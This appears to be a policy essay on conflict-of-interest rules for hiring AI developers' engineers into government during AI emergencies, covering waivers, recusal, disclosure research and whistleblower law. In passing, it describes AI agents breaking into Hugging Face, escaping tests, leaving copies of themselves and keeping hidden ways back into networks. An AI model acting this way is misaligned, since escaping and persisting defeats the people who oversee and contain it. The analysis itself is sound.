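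The Army's Detachment 201 makes technology executives part-time reserve officers with the rank of lieutenant colonel. The first four, in June 2025, included Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer at the time. The Next Web counted seven members after a second group joined in June 2026. An Army spokesman, quoted in *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025), said the officers did not need a general recusal from Pentagon business because they were "not making acquisition decisions". But section 208 also covers advice and investigation, so this would be a weak defence if an officer helped to diagnose his own company's model. The scheme's advantage is that its members are sworn in before an emergency begins.

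### Contractors

Section 208 normally does not apply to contractors, because they are not government employees. However, a contractor whom officials supervise day to day like their own staff may count as an employee, whatever the contract says. If the need is unusually urgent, an agency can skip full competition and sign a contract quickly.

Federal purchasing rules mainly address organisations' conflicts of interest. For example, an agency should avoid paying a company to assess its own product, although a senior official can waive this in writing if the government's interest requires it. The rules cover individual consultants' savings much less closely, and most consultants file no public financial disclosure. An agency can add stricter terms to the contract, such as a duty to sell shares, but it would be negotiating them with someone it needed urgently and who could refuse.

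### Two tests for a waiver

For anyone section 208 does cover, the remaining option is a waiver, and section 208(b) provides two kinds. The first, in paragraph (1), is open to any official. She must fully disclose her interest, and the person responsible for her appointment must find in writing, before she starts work on the matter, that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of her services. The second, in paragraph (3), is open only to special government employees who serve, or may serve, on a federal advisory committee. It requires a finding that the need for the employee's services outweighs the potential for a conflict.

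The test that best suits an emergency is therefore unavailable to most people who would work in one. Under the first test, a large shareholding still counts as large, however urgently the government needs the expert. The ethics regulations let the official consider that need, along with the value of her interest compared with her other assets, the importance of her role and the sensitivity of the matter, but the finding must still be about her integrity.

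A government could make the second test available by setting up an advisory committee on AI incidents in advance and appointing developers' staff to it. If it waited until an incident, it would first have to charter the committee, and the committee would normally have to announce its meetings 15 days ahead. Members could advise on a fault but could not run the response.

Presidents have delegated their own waiver power to agency heads, and to the White House Counsel for White House staff and presidential committees. Agencies may delegate it further. They are supposed to consult the Office of Government Ethics first where practicable, but the law sets no waiting period, so an official could sign a waiver the day she received the request. Most of the delay comes from listing and valuing the expert's holdings. The agency must give the public a copy of the waiver on request, though it may remove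 some information, and the Office of Government Ethics keeps an online database.

Sacks received his first waiver on 5 March 2025, about six weeks after he began work. The White House Counsel, David Warrington, waived any conflict "regarding particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", according to the text in The Lever's *Trump issues ethics waiver for his AI crypto czar*. Fortune (2025), citing the memorandum, reported that Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had by then sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency-related holdings, including at least $85 million of his own.

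The wording covers rules for the whole industry but not a case about a named company, such as an investigation of one cryptocurrency exchange. Senator Elizabeth Warren still objected, in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, that the public could not check the waiver's factual claims because Sacks's financial disclosure had not been released.

Sacks later received a waiver for AI as well. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he had sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but that he and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, a specialist in government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called his waivers a "sham", saying they lacked rigorous and objective analysis. The number of investments does not settle whether she is right, because small stakes in 400 firms may matter less than a large stake in one. Much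 depends on how the stakes were valued, and an outsider could not repeat that valuation.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) granted a much narrower waiver on 28 May 2026, which NOTUS's *'Huge Red Flag'* reported in July. It went to an official in the SEC's inspector general's office whose shares in Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft made up 10% of the official's assets, excluding property. The official was investigating someone else but would probably have to demand records from the three companies. The SEC's head of human resources signed the waiver and limited it to such requests, describing the companies as "repositories of records concerning their users".

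This is a reasonable argument for a waiver, and it could apply to an investigator who needed a cloud provider's logs to trace a runaway agent. The SEC's decision to remove the official's name and position is harder to defend. No other agency had done so in the more than 250 waivers issued since President Trump took office. An SEC ethics lawyer cited a rule that lets agencies withhold unusually detailed information about a person's finances, but a name is not financial information.

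Neither precedent would help Ana much. Sacks's first waiver excluded cases about particular companies, and the SEC's excluded any investigation of companies whose shares the official owned. Ana would need permission to play a central part in an investigation of the company that holds her $4 million.

### Earlier emergencies

In both world wars, executives worked for the US government for a nominal salary of one dollar a year, because the ban on voluntary services made it difficult to employ them for nothing. In the Second World War, their companies usually kept paying them, and many worked in the agencies that decided what each factory would make.

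Harry Truman's Senate committee on war production criticised this arrangement in January 1942. It mainly worried that the executives would see the country's needs as their industries saw them, and that their companies would gain from their contacts and inside knowledge. It did not accuse most of them of dishonesty. The year before, it had found that defence officials relied on Alcoa, the dominant producer, to tell them whether the country had enough aluminium. Alcoa had been too optimistic, and it had an interest in keeping new competitors out.

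Donald Nelson, a former Sears executive who had just taken charge of war production, told the committee that he could not fill the jobs at government salaries. Many of the men had taken on mortgages and other commitments based on their company pay. The committee let Nelson keep the men but maintained its objection. Both sides had reasonable arguments, and the episode did not show whether higher government salaries would have attracted equally good people who had cut ties with their companies.

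In 1961 President Kennedy told Congress that the government needed "part-time experts to help deal with problems of increasing complexity". The following year Congress passed the present conflict-of-interest laws, including the category of special government employee, which allowed short-term advisers to keep their outside jobs if they stayed out of matters affecting their own finances.

In 2008 the Treasury avoided that condition. Its secretary, Henry Paulson, a former head of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, brought in several former colleagues to help with the financial crisis. One of them, Dan Jester, came as an outside contractor. The New York Times later reported that he still owned Goldman shares while he worked on the rescue of the insurer AIG, from which Goldman received billions of dollars. Paulson had sold his own shares but had promised to stay out of matters involving Goldman.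 He obtained a waiver of that promise on 17 September, the day after the government agreed to rescue AIG. The waiver is good evidence that the formal process can move quickly when senior officials want it to.

When Congress funded the bank rescues in October 2008, it required the Treasury to regulate conflicts of interest among the people working on them. The Treasury issued interim rules for contractors in January 2009, after officials had already made many of the most important decisions.

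Operation Warp Speed, the programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, used the same route in 2020. Its chief adviser, Moncef Slaoui, had led vaccine research at the drug company GSK and sat on the board of Moderna, which was developing a leading candidate. He left the board and sold Moderna options worth about $12 million, but refused to sell roughly $10 million of GSK shares, which he called his retirement. As a federal official he would have needed a waiver to work on GSK's vaccine. The government instead hired him as a contractor for one dollar, and he did not have to file the public disclosure required of senior officials. That July the government promised GSK and its partner Sanofi up to $2.1 billion.

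It is hard to say how much Slaoui's legal status sped up the vaccine programme. Defenders of these arrangements can note that regulators authorised the first vaccine about seven months after his appointment, and that he might have turned the job down if he had had to sell his shares. But the companies had begun their work before he arrived, the programme had billions of dollars to spend, and the government could have written a waiver in days if his financial interest had been small enough to justify one.

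That last condition is the best argument that contractor status was an evasion. The government used that status for Slaoui, whose shareholding would have made a waiver hard to grant, so the rule did not apply in the kind of case Congress wrote it for. Nobody has shown that Slaoui favoured GSK, but without public disclosure, outsiders had to rely on press reports and his own account to judge whether he might have.

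### Where Ana, Ben and Chloe would fit

Ben is the easiest to hire. An agency could appoint him as a temporary expert within days, pay his salary, and treat him as a special government employee for up to 130 days. His past job at A would not bar him, but if he has a new job and wants to keep it, the agency would have to check whether the investigation could affect his new employer's finances.

Ana could become a special government employee just as quickly, but she would still need a waiver to investigate A, and her $4 million stake makes one unlikely. The Tech Force opinion would not help, because it does not cover start-ups and assumes that she stays away from A's affairs. If the government insisted on using her in the investigation, it would probably have to hire her as a contractor, as it did Slaoui. It would have to waive the purchasing rules if the contract was with A itself, and it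 could expect critics to ask why someone with $4 million at stake was helping to decide whether A was at fault.

If Chloe stayed on B's staff, she would probably need a waiver to advise on suspending A's model, because a suspension could send customers to B within days. An official might find it easier to grant a waiver for a narrower task, such as explaining how agents of this type leave themselves a way back into a network. She could do that without seeing A's training records or helping decide when its model went back on sale.

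## Recusal when the conflicted expert may be the only one

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to give the work to someone else. An agency with hundreds of qualified staff loses little when one of them steps aside, but in an AI emergency the conflicted expert may be the only person on the team who can interpret the logs.

### Recusal, screening, disclosure and removal

Recusal means staying out of a matter because of a conflict of interest. The official keeps her post and legal powers but does not use them in that matter. As director of the Office of Government Ethics, Potts (1999) warned in his memo *Recusal Obligation and Screening Arrangements* that preliminary discussions, interim evaluations and supervising subordinates can all count as taking part. So Ana could not recuse herself just by leaving the room before the decision if she had spent all week analysing A's logs.

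Screening puts recusal into practice. A colleague might sort the official's papers and meeting requests so that the matter never reaches her, while another manager supervises her staff on it. She remains personally responsible if the screen fails. Screening is much harder to arrange in a crisis team of six people who share one office and one message channel.

Disclosure means telling other people about the interest, but does not by itself change who does the work. Removal takes the person out of the job altogether.

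Recusal works best when the conflict affects only a small part of someone's duties. Potts noted that it stops being workable if an official must frequently abstain from matters critical to her job. A surge expert with a conflict over the one incident she was hired to investigate would have to abstain from the work she was hired to do.

### The one-year rule and Ben

Section 208 deals with financial interests, but a separate impartiality rule, section 2635.502 of Title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, also covers personal and professional ties. It applies to cases that involve specific parties, such as an investigation of A. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), an official's "covered relationships" include those with her household, her close relatives, the employers of her spouse, parents and children, and anyone she has worked for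 within the last year. If one of them is a party to the case, and a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality, she should stay out unless her agency clears her, and her reputation for honesty is irrelevant.

Ben left A 14 months ago, so his old job no longer counts, but officials are supposed to use the same process if some other tie would raise doubts. In one of the rule's examples, a Defense Department employee is testing a jet engine made by a division that their lifelong best friend runs. The employee could justifiably conclude that a reasonable person would question their impartiality. Ben would be in a similar position if his best friend led the team that trained the failed model. Ordinary friendships with former colleagues are a harder case, and it is largely up to Ben to mention them.

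If Ben had left only ten months ago, he would probably need an authorisation. An agency official would have to decide whether the government's interest in his help outweighed the concern that people might question the integrity of its work. Unlike the ordinary waiver under section 208, this test lets the official weigh the government's need directly against the conflict. The official may consider six factors:

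- the nature of the relationship;
- the effect of the case on A's finances;
- the importance of Ben's role, including how much discretion he would have;
- the sensitivity of the matter;
- the difficulty of giving the work to someone else;
- any changes to his duties that would reduce the doubts.

The difficulty of replacing Ben would count in favour of authorising him, and the sensitivity of the case would count against it. In one of the rule's examples, a new employee of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is assigned to investigate insider trading at the brokerage house where they recently worked. The agency may be unable to authorise this, even though the employee has cut all financial ties. In another, a tax auditor whose child has just joined the company under audit may be allowed to finish, because the audit is nearly complete, nobody else knows the case intimately, and other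 people will review the result.

Ben might be as hard to replace as the auditor, but his investigation would only be starting, and nobody else might be able to review his conclusions properly. An official could reasonably let him explain A's systems to the team but not decide what caused the failure.

Once authorised, Ben could not later cite his old job as grounds for recusing himself, even if the findings became awkward for his friends. But the agency does not have to put the authorisation in writing unless he asks, so the public might never learn of it.

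This route is not available to Ana, because an agency cannot use it to permit something section 208 forbids. Her tie to A also won't end while A expects her to return.

The one-year period is a compromise. Ben's loyalty to A probably lasted more than a year after he left, but his knowledge of its systems became less useful every month. The rule therefore restricts former employees when they know the most about their old company's current models.

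### Ian Hogarth's agreement

Britain has no direct equivalent of section 208. The Civil Service Management Code, which sets civil servants' terms of employment, forbids them to take part in decisions that could affect the value of their private investments. They must declare relevant business interests and shareholdings, and follow their department's instructions on keeping, selling or managing them. Secondees usually remain employees of the organisation that lent them, so a department normally has to apply these standards through the secondment agreement. If Ana went to UK AISI and broke the terms, she would usually face contractual or disciplinary action, whereas in the United States she could be committing a crime.

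Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, came under a different code, which covers board members of public bodies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) sets out an agreement that took effect on his appointment in June 2023. He held investments in four companies that fell directly within the institute's work. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to make no personal gain from his investment in Stability AI. He also gave up his investment in Faculty, an AI company that the department considered out of scope.

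The sale price was the value of the shares on the date he became chair. If a stake was worth £1 million that day and £3 million when he sold it, he would receive £1 million. This is a good way to handle shares in private companies, which take months to sell, because the seller stops benefiting from a rise in their value as soon as the government appoints him. A government could offer surge experts similar terms, but it would need a willing buyer, and the terms would not help Ana with her unvested shares.

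Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm. He agreed to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope, and out of government purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest. He also promised not to pass on non-public information. These terms suit a part-time chair with a long appointment, but they are less useful when a government wants an engineer from the responsible developer by that evening.

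### Paul Christiano's promised recusal

In September 2026 Paul Christiano became a director of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. He had led alignment research at OpenAI before joining CAISI, the US government's AI centre. The foundation's announcement describes him as a current senior technical adviser at CAISI. According to a footnote, he will recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations".

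News reports gave different versions. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes his government role in the past tense. According to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026), he had left CAISI but still advised an office in the Commerce Department, and would stay out of government work related to OpenAI, including model evaluations. That version would still let him test Anthropic's models, which the Foundation's version rules out. The Foundation's statement is the better evidence because it comes from one of the parties.

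The wider promise also makes more sense because the Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI, and under section 208 the Foundation's interests count as Christiano's. If he found a dangerous flaw in a rival's model, OpenAI might gain customers.

But evaluating frontier models was central to his government work, so the promise makes him much less useful as an adviser. If OpenAI's agents caused another incident, the government could not ask him to help. If Anthropic's agents did, someone would have to decide whether diagnosing an incident counts as a model evaluation. He had handled an earlier conflict differently, by leaving Anthropic's oversight body when he joined the government in 2024, according to Financial News.

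### The removal of Collin Burns

Collin Burns had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before the government chose him to run CAISI in April 2026. Accounts differ on how far he got. The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), reported that he started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Mitchell (2026), in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, wrote that he was still going through onboarding when the Commerce Department picked Chris Fall instead.

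Both may be true, because a new employee can still be filling in forms on his fourth day. The Daily Signal notes that its story originally said Burns would leave CAISI. That wording fits the Post's account better than it fits the idea that he never arrived.

It is less certain that Burns gave up valuable Anthropic shares to take the job. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, made that claim in a social media post criticising the decision. Ball may well have known, but his post does not establish how many shares Burns held or what he did with them.

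For someone who had just left Anthropic, the impartiality rule would normally have required recusal from Anthropic's cases for a year. That would have seriously limited a director of CAISI, which tests the models of only a few developers, because Anthropic's Mythos was one of the models causing most concern at the time. A government could reasonably prefer a director who could work on all of them. But according to the Post's sources, officials were concerned about Burns's past at a company that was fighting with the administration, and some senior figures had not known about his selection in advance. Recusal can't resolve that kind of political objection. If Ball was right about the shares, Burns had made the financial sacrifice that ethics officials usually want and lost the job anyway, which other candidates from AI companies would have noticed.

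### The argument from necessity

When a conflicted expert looks indispensable, the case for using her usually has three premises:

1. Only the developer's own people can diagnose the fault in time.
2. Delay would cost more than bias.
3. Officials can correct any bias later.

If all three are true, the government should let Ana investigate despite her $4 million stake in A.

The claim that only insiders can make the diagnosis is more plausible for the cause of a failure than for its containment, where victims and outside security firms can do more. Even if only insiders can find the cause, the government can question Ana as a witness without giving her any say in the conclusion. But a witness may answer only the questions she is asked, and investigators who have never trained a frontier model may not know what to ask.

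Whether delay costs more than bias depends on the case. Suppose Ana could find the cause five days sooner than an independent team, and each day of delay costs the public $20 million. Using her would save $100 million. Suppose also that she is ten percentage points more likely than the team to produce a skewed finding, such as blaming a customer's settings when the cause was a flaw in A's training, and that acting on this finding would cost $500 million. The expected cost of her bias is 10% of $500 million, or $50 million. That is less than the $100 million she would save, so the government should use her.

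In general, it should use the insider if

days saved × cost per day > extra chance of a skewed finding × cost of that finding.

With the other figures unchanged, the answer reverses if delay costs less than $10 million a day, if Ana saves less than two and a half days, if the extra chance of a skewed finding exceeds 20 percentage points, or if such a finding would cost more than $1 billion. The table shows that whether the same expert is the right choice depends on the situation.

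| Situation | Value of five days saved | Expected cost of bias | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents still active; delay costs $20 million a day | $100 million | $50 million | Use Ana |
| A has switched the model off; delay costs $4 million a day | $20 million | $50 million | Wait |
| Model off, and a later review would catch four in five skewed findings before they did harm | $20 million | $10 million | Use Ana |
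| Agents still active, but a false all-clear would cost $5 billion | $100 million | $500 million | Wait |

Nobody has measured the extra chance of a skewed finding in an AI incident, so a real official would have to guess it. The guess should allow for the other team's mistakes. If independent investigators were eight points more likely than Ana to go wrong through ignorance, her net disadvantage would be only two points. The estimate of days saved may also come from A, which has an interest in making its staff look irreplaceable.

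The claim that only insiders understand the fault conflicts with the claim that officials can correct bias later, because finding Ana's mistake would take someone else who can diagnose the fault. Both claims can be true only if outsiders could diagnose it given more time, and if someone preserves the logs for them.

Ana's financial interest also pushes her towards the mistake that is much harder to undo. If she wrongly advised keeping the model off, A could restart it a week later, although A might have lost customers. If she wrongly called it safe, its agents might by then have entered more systems or left copies of themselves.

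People also struggle to discard advice after learning that it is unreliable. Cain's Carnegie Mellon doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population. Each first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some were also warned that the person who supplied it wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

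### An experiment on disclosure

Officials who use a conflicted expert often fall back on disclosing her interest and expecting everyone to allow for it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether this works.

In one experiment, 147 students estimated the value of six jars of coins, each worth between $10 and $30. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew this range. Guessers read an adviser's suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from a metre away before making their estimate. Guessers always earned more for being accurate. In one group, advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. In the other two groups, advisers earned more if the guess was too high, and guessers in one of these groups read a note in bold type disclosing this.

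The jars were worth $18.16 on average. These were the results:

| Average | No conflict | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Guesser's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

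Conflicted advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when their conflict was disclosed. Guessers trusted the advice somewhat less, but not by enough to offset the added exaggeration, and their errors grew. They also earned less, though the difference in pay narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice, or because they feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. In a later experiment, participants did judge biased advice less unethical if a disclosure came first.

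In the coin experiment, students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice pushed the average guess towards the truth even as individual guesses became less accurate. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore avoided this problem in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) by using the sale prices of real houses in Pittsburgh and keeping each adviser with the same guesser for four rounds. Guessers again earned less when the conflict was disclosed. Sunita Sah repeated the study in 2019 and confirmed that disclosure made advisers more biased, but found little or no sign that it changed the guessers' estimates or accuracy. Disclosure's effect on advisers is therefore better established than its effect on the people they advise.

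Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias, especially when listeners get feedback or can punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that advisers in those experiments could mislead only by lying, and that listeners could often catch them. Cain is defending his own results, but the distinction matters in an AI incident, where experts can honestly disagree for weeks about whether a failure came from training or from a customer's settings. A biased answer would be hard to expose, and the expert might sincerely believe it.

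Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, describe an experiment in which people chose between two prize draws, one worth more than twice as much as the other. When an adviser with a hidden interest recommended the worse draw, 52% took it, but 81% did when the adviser disclosed the interest, although they trusted the advice less. They felt uncomfortable implying that the adviser was corrupt or denying the adviser a reward.

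*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) reports two changes that reduced this pressure. Compliance was 84% when advisers disclosed the interest themselves and 52% when a third party did. In another experiment, compliance fell from 88% to 50% when people could reconsider after the adviser had left. An agency could easily copy both changes by having an ethics official describe Ana's interests to the team before she spoke and having the team decide after she had gone.

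Admitting bias can increase an expert's influence. Sah and her colleagues showed about 450 men a video of a surgeon discussing treatments for prostate cancer. When he added that he was biased towards surgery because he was a surgeon, the share who chose surgery rose from 65% to 74%, apparently because the remark made him seem more expert. An engineer who told officials "I helped build this model, so I may be biased" might gain influence in the same way.

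These experiments mostly involved students or members of the public, and small rewards. Experienced officials may be harder to sway, and an engineer whose work other people will check has more reason to be careful. Loewenstein and colleagues found that a second opinion helped people discount biased advice only when they knew which adviser had a conflict, the bias was obvious, and both opinions arrived at the same time. In an AI emergency, the independent opinion would probably arrive several days after Ana's.

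## Loyalty to the employer and the flow of information

If Ana gave up her $4 million of shares but kept her job, she would still return to A when the investigation ended. Her manager there would decide on her next promotion, and she would again work beside the people whose decisions she had just examined. Ben, a former employee, no longer has a manager at A, but he may have signed terms that limit what he can say about the company.

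A loyal expert can mislead officials without saying anything false. Ana might spend two days testing whether a customer's settings caused the failure before looking at A's training. She might not mention odd behavior from an earlier training run because a colleague asked for time to check it.

A secondee also answers to two organisations. Ana still owes A loyalty and confidentiality under her contract, while her government post requires her to put the public interest first. These duties would conflict if one of A's lawyers called to ask how the work was going. A secondment agreement can reduce the problem by stating which duty prevails and forbidding A to ask about the work.

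### What an expert may tell the government

Developers normally require staff to sign confidentiality agreements that outlast the job. Ben may still use his general skills, such as tracing an agent's commands through a log. But A's unpublished methods remain its trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that A takes reasonable steps to protect. Ben could tell officials that rewarding speed often teaches models to cut corners, because that is general knowledge. Investigators would learn much more if he told them that A doubled its reward for speed last March, but he would probably be revealing a trade secret.

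US law gives him some protection. Section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code exempts people from liability under trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That would probably cover Ben if officials suspected a crime or a breach of a safety law. It is less likely to help if a model escaped from a test and harmed nobody, because there might be no violation to investigate. The section also refers only to trade secret law, so A might still try to sue him for breach of contract.

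A formal demand would be safer for Ben because confidentiality agreements commonly allow legally required disclosures. CAISSI works through voluntary agreements, so it would probably need another agency to issue the demand. A could also release Ben from his confidentiality duties in writing within an hour, but it might limit the release to certain subjects.

Some alumni have also faced non-disparagement terms, which forbid them to criticise the company. An accurate diagnosis could breach these terms if it made A look careless. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. He risked losing nearly $2 million of vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A developer may therefore have financial leverage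 even over an alumnus whose shares have fully vested.

That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. British law gives workers more protection. Under the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, a contract cannot stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. Such a disclosure can be about a danger to health or safety even if nobody has broken the law.

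### Whistleblower protection in late 2026

An investigation may also depend on people the government did not think to call. One of Ana's colleagues might know that A had given officials incomplete logs, and would have to decide whether to risk being fired by saying so. Whistleblower laws are meant to reduce that risk by forbidding retaliation.

According to Sayidali and colleagues, the United States had no single federal whistleblower law in August 2026, and its rules left large gaps in protection for AI staff. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they work for the government. Federal protections for private employees generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of illegal conduct. An OpenAI employee who had foreseen the break-in at Hugging Face and warned officials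 might therefore have had no protection.

Even if Ana counted as a government employee during her secondment, the federal Act would not help her much. It restricts what government agencies can do to their staff, so it would not stop A from giving her a worse job when she returned.

California's SB 53 protects some AI staff, but its threshold for warnings about safety is high. Sayidali and colleagues put it at a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies. The law mainly protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that logs were missing might not be covered.

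Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI companies. An employee would need only a reasonable belief that the danger existed, according to suggested amendments published by the whistleblower organisation AIWI (2026). The bill also covers former employees, and people who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement, back pay and damages, according to a press statement carried by Capitol Releases. The bill would therefore help both Ana and Ben, although a court order for back pay might come long after the emergency. An employee would also struggle to prove that a manager had denied her a promotion because of what she told the government.

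In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, also contains whistleblower provisions. All of these were still proposals on 20 August. Congress was also considering broader AI legislation in early December, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three proposals for regulating frontier developers.

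### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, about a month after METR published its report.

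OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It described a "thorough investigation" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reported that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, and said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

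Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company had given a different reason for dismissing her, accusing her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had received that access for recruiting and that the IT department had not removed it when she asked.

Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. In a joint letter of 8 October, described in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information.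 They feared that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting other outside auditors.

The public evidence does not show which side is right. OpenAI has not described what Korbak sent or which rule he broke, and his account of the conversation is the only public evidence that METR came up. Korbak could also have been doing his job when he spoke to METR and still have shared a document he should have cleared first. If so, much would depend on how clear OpenAI's rules were and whether it enforced them equally on other staff.

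An earlier dismissal at OpenAI raised similar questions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, said he received a formal warning for sending the board a memo on security. He said that when OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relayed this account in *OpenAI #8* but noted that it depended on Aschenbrenner's word.

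Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, an engineer at another company who read Korbak's account could reasonably become more careful about talking to investigators. She might send every answer through a lawyer, which would slow an emergency investigation, or answer only what officials specifically asked. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so more people will soon face this choice. A written list of what a contact may share, agreed before she starts, would protect her and make a real breach easier to prove.

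### What may leak back to the developer

Investigators have to share some information with A, because its engineers may need to see a victim's logs before they can repair the model. But A could gain an unfair advantage if it learned which of its employees had spoken to officials, which of its explanations the officials doubted, or what penalty they would accept. If A knew that the government would settle for a two-month suspension, it would have no reason to offer a longer one. Ana could give A this advantage without copying any files, by returning to work and joining a meeting about the company's defence.

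The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of Title 18, is the best-known federal law on the subject, but it gives only partial protection. It makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information they learned in their work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. The Act covers facts about a company's operations and finances as well as trade secrets. It would apply if Chloe joined the government and passed A's training records to B. It probably wouldn't apply if Ana told A what penalty officials had in mind, because that information belongs to the government rather than a company.

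Federal ethics rules do cover the government's own plans, since they forbid employees from using non-public information to further private interests. But the usual sanction is discipline, which would do little to deter Ana if her posting ended on Friday. In a serious case, prosecutors might use the laws against obstructing an investigation, but they would generally have to prove that she acted corruptly.

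The Trade Secrets Act also does not normally apply to contractors. If an agency hired Ana as a contractor to avoid section 208, it would lose this safeguard too unless it wrote similar duties into her contract.

The accounting industry provides an example of information leaking from a regulator to a company. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the work of American audit firms and keeps secret which audits it plans to examine. In the 2010s KPMG, which had done badly in these inspections, recruited several of the board's staff. One brought confidential inspection plans with him. Later an official still at the board, who wanted a job at KPMG, passed on more. KPMG staff then reworked the files for some of the listed audits before the inspectors saw them.

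Even an impartial inspector could have reached the wrong conclusion, because the evidence had changed. An AI developer that knew which logs the government planned to request could similarly prepare them in advance. Prosecutors treated the KPMG leaks as fraud, but a 2022 ruling made that harder. In a case about leaked plans for Medicare payments, a federal appeals court in New York ruled that a regulator's confidential plans were not property under the fraud laws.

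Another law, section 207 of Title 18, restricts what officials do after they leave the government. Its broadest ban is permanent and also covers special government employees. Anyone who worked personally and substantially on a case involving specific parties may never contact the government on another party's behalf to influence that case. Once Ana returned to A, she could not call CAISSI to argue that it should let the model back on the market.

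Section 207 also has a shorter ban on cases that were only pending under an official's authority, and a cooling-off period for senior staff. The cooling-off period probably wouldn't apply to most surge experts, because they are too junior or serve too briefly.

The permanent ban does not stop Ana from working for A, or from helping its lawyers prepare their arguments as long as she keeps the government's information confidential. That condition would be hard to enforce. If she advised the lawyers to drop a weak argument, nobody could tell whether she was using her technical judgement or remembering what an official had said. The ban also has an exception for people who contact the government solely to provide scientific or technological information under procedures the agency has approved. Ana might therefore be able to explain a repair to CAISSI, but the explanation could easily turn into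 an argument for restarting the model.

### Whether the hope of a job softens officials

An official who has never worked for a developer may still want to work for one later. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic also hired Rishi Sunak as an adviser that year. As prime minister, he had founded Britain's AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI. Paul Christiano moved to the OpenAI Foundation's board. Government staff can see from these examples that such moves are possible, though the moves are not evidence that anyone softened a decision.

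The pay gap gives many government experts a reason to consider a job at an AI developer. But people who turned down millions of dollars to join UK AISI are probably less interested in money than most of their peers, so critics should not assume they are waiting for an offer.

Economists who have studied whether officials treat possible employers differently have two main theories. An official might be lenient to please a future employer, or she might be tough because a strong record shows that she is good at her job.

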